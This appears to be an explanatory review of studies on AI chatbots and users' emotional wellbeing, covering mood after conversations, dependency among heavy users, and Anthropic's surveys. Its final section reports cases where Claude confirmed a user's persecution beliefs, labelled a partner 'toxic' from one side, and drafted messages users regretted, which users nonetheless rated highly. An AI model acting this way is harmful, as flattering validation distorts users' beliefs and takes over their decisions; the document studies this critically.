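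A user's mood after each conversation and her lasting wellbeing can move in opposite directions. If Claude makes her evenings bearable, she may feel better every night but never join a choir where she would have made friends.

Anthropic measured only the sentiment users expressed within single conversations. According to Axios, the researchers did not follow individual users over time because they looked only at clusters of conversations from many people to protect users' privacy.

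Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, told Axios that relieving someone's anxiety or depression very briefly is not the goal. "We're after durable benefits," he said. He was confident that the field would reach that goal, but thought it would take large, rigorous trials that run longer.

### How people feel after a conversation

People who regularly turn to AI for emotional support tend to report that it lifts their mood. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, had 24 such people keep diaries for two weeks, and 22 of them described difficult feelings that gave way to positive ones during or after a conversation. All 24 participants already used AI this way at least weekly, so the study probably missed people who had tried it and felt no better.

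Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) note in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* that earlier studies often found a momentary boost to wellbeing after a conversation with AI. They add that those studies did not establish whether discussing a problem helped, or whether a friendly conversation about any personal subject would have helped as much.

People's reactions also depend on whether they wanted to talk to an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people in the United States to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The final analysis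 covered 944 people.

Among people who had chosen AI, those who talked to one rated the conversation much higher than those who talked to a human did, by 0.72 points for empathy and 1.22 points for satisfaction. People who had wanted a human but got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but did not report significantly more empathy or enjoyment. A language model rated the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen AI, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies.

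These are ratings of a conversation, so they don't show that anyone left in a better mood. They do suggest a limit on Anthropic's result, because everyone in its sample had opened Claude themselves. Some presumably wanted an AI, while others would have preferred a friend but had nobody to call at that hour. Patients sent to Claude by a health service while they waited for a therapist might react less warmly than these users did. The experiments also don't show how Claude compares with a therapist or close friend, since the human partners were other participants.

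### Wellbeing over the following weeks

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a randomized controlled trial to test whether personal advice from AI has lasting benefits. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a subject and answered questions about it. Most then discussed that subject with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Participants rated their mood and wellbeing before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% returned.

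At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

Receiving personal advice temporarily reduced participants' wellbeing, but by the follow-up their wellbeing did not differ from that of people who had chatted about hobbies. The temporary drop may have occurred because discussing a failing relationship for 20 minutes brings it to mind in a way that discussing gardening does not. Participants did report higher wellbeing when the model had access to their personal details than when it didn't, but that compares two kinds of advice, not advice with hobby chat.

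Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one. It tested one conversation that the researchers had arranged, and many participants were probably less troubled than someone who opens Claude at midnight because they can't sleep. The researchers also blocked potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without that filter, 22 people would have received at least one. Still, the trial is fairly strong evidence against a large lasting benefit from a single advice session. A separate randomized trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no discernible long-term benefit from sustained use of AI, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

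In a more recent experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they went back to using AI. The statistical evidence is only moderate, because a difference in loneliness at least as large as the one at the end of the fourteen days would occur by chance about 3% of the time if giving up AI had no effect. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better for it.

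Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for comfort. Most (84.4%) used it most often for productivity, and some said that without AI they had asked other people for help with tasks. An assistant might therefore make people lonelier by helping with ordinary work, even if its emotional conversations go well. Anthropic's 2025 study could not have detected this, because it excluded the 97% of conversations that were not affective.

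### Heavy use and emotional dependency

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined dependency more directly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) first compared heavy users and randomly selected users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with the model aloud. They used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, and collected 4,076 responses to a short survey. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues.

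They could see this because they linked the classifiers' labels to user accounts, although no person read the conversations. This is more intrusive than Anthropic's method of looking only at clusters, but it lets a company study individual users over time.

The second part was a 28-day randomized trial with 981 people, who had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

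In both parts, very heavy users showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported socializing less. In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer or were lonelier at the start tended to have worse outcomes. Voice was associated with better wellbeing than text once the researchers accounted for time spent.

The trial does not show that heavy use causes dependence, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Dependence may lead to heavy use, or a bad month may increase both. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison with people who went without it. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the final analysis left out those who dropped out, skipped too many daily tasks or barely used the chatbot, and these may well have included people who disliked the conversations.

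Study 4 in Shi and colleagues' paper is this same trial of 981 people, with one added outcome. Over the 28 days, the share of participants who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal ones. Because topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused the difference. A gradual shift like this is one way dependency could begin, though preferring AI for such conversations is not itself dependency, and most participants would still choose a human.

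Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers found that people who used Character.AI's chatbots more heavily for companionship reported lower wellbeing, according to *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*. Character.AI is built for conversations with invented characters, which makes it very different from Claude.

The best figures for Claude itself come from the disempowerment study of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues found severe reliance or dependency in about one in 2,500 conversations. Some of these involved people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and became distressed at the thought of losing access. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. The share of users affected could be higher or lower than one in 2,500, because the researchers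 counted conversations and did not follow people between them.

### Anthropic's 2026 wellbeing survey

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use*, published on 2 December 2026, surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), Anthropic matched their answers to records of their use. Participants rated their life satisfaction and relationships, how capable they felt, and how well they knew themselves. Just under 70% said that life was going well or very well, which is close to the figure for the general public.

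How people approached AI was more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude, according to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Anthropic scored how deliberately people used AI and how well they could control their use. People with higher scores did better on all four measures, and the correlation was strongest for self-knowledge (0.36). Time spent, active days and number of conversations had no clear relationship with wellbeing. On a question related to dependency, 69% said they could easily go a day without AI.

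A correlation of 0.36 means deliberate use statistically accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge (0.36 × 0.36), but it doesn't show which one influences the other. People who know their own minds may find it easier to use AI deliberately. The two measures may also overlap, since someone who sees themselves as thoughtful and self-controlled is likely to score well on both. Anthropic could test whether deliberate use improves wellbeing by randomly assigning some users a feature that encourages such use and comparing them with users who don't get it.

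The weak link between amount of use and wellbeing is compatible with the OpenAI and MIT results, which concerned the very heaviest users. A small group can be doing badly even if use and wellbeing are unrelated among everyone else.

Between March and September, average life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships barely changed among the people who answered both surveys. Their sense of capability fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12, with the steepest decline among young adults. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) says AI is not to blame, because the fall was unrelated to how much people used Claude. That goes too far, because how people use AI could affect their confidence even if the amount of use doesn't. But without a comparison group of people who don't use AI, nobody can tell whether their sense of capability would have fallen anyway.

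The survey improves on the 2025 study because it measured wellbeing directly and questioned the same people again after six months. But it covered AI use in general, which for most people is largely practical, so it does not show whether emotional conversations with Claude help. Fewer than three in ten participants answered the follow-up, and those who did may have been more content with their lives or with Claude than those who didn't.

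### Whether users approve of what is good for them

Users' reactions in the moment would be a reasonable guide to their longer-term interests if they could reliably tell when a conversation was good for them. Sharma and colleagues tested this using more than 500,000 Claude.ai interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with its own judgments, or take over decisions that the user should make.

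Users gave conversations with each of the three kinds of risk a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's theory that others were persecuting them, declared a partner "toxic" after hearing one side, or wrote a complete message for the user to send to an ex.

Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or judgment. Some users sent a message Claude had written, then came back and said things like "I should have listened to my own intuition." The low ratings partly result from the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably, even though some had apparently lost money or ended relationships over those beliefs.

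Anthropic cautions that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and are more likely to rate conversations that stand out. The researchers also could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But the ratings show that a user's approval in the moment is a poor guide to their interests, at least in conversations of this kind, and expressed sentiment probably has the same problem.

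People's preferences also matter in training, because companies use them to shape how their models reply. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and generated 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model, which scores replies by how much people would probably favor them, to select the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the rest. On these prompts, selecting for what people prefer neither noticeably worsened the problem nor corrected it.
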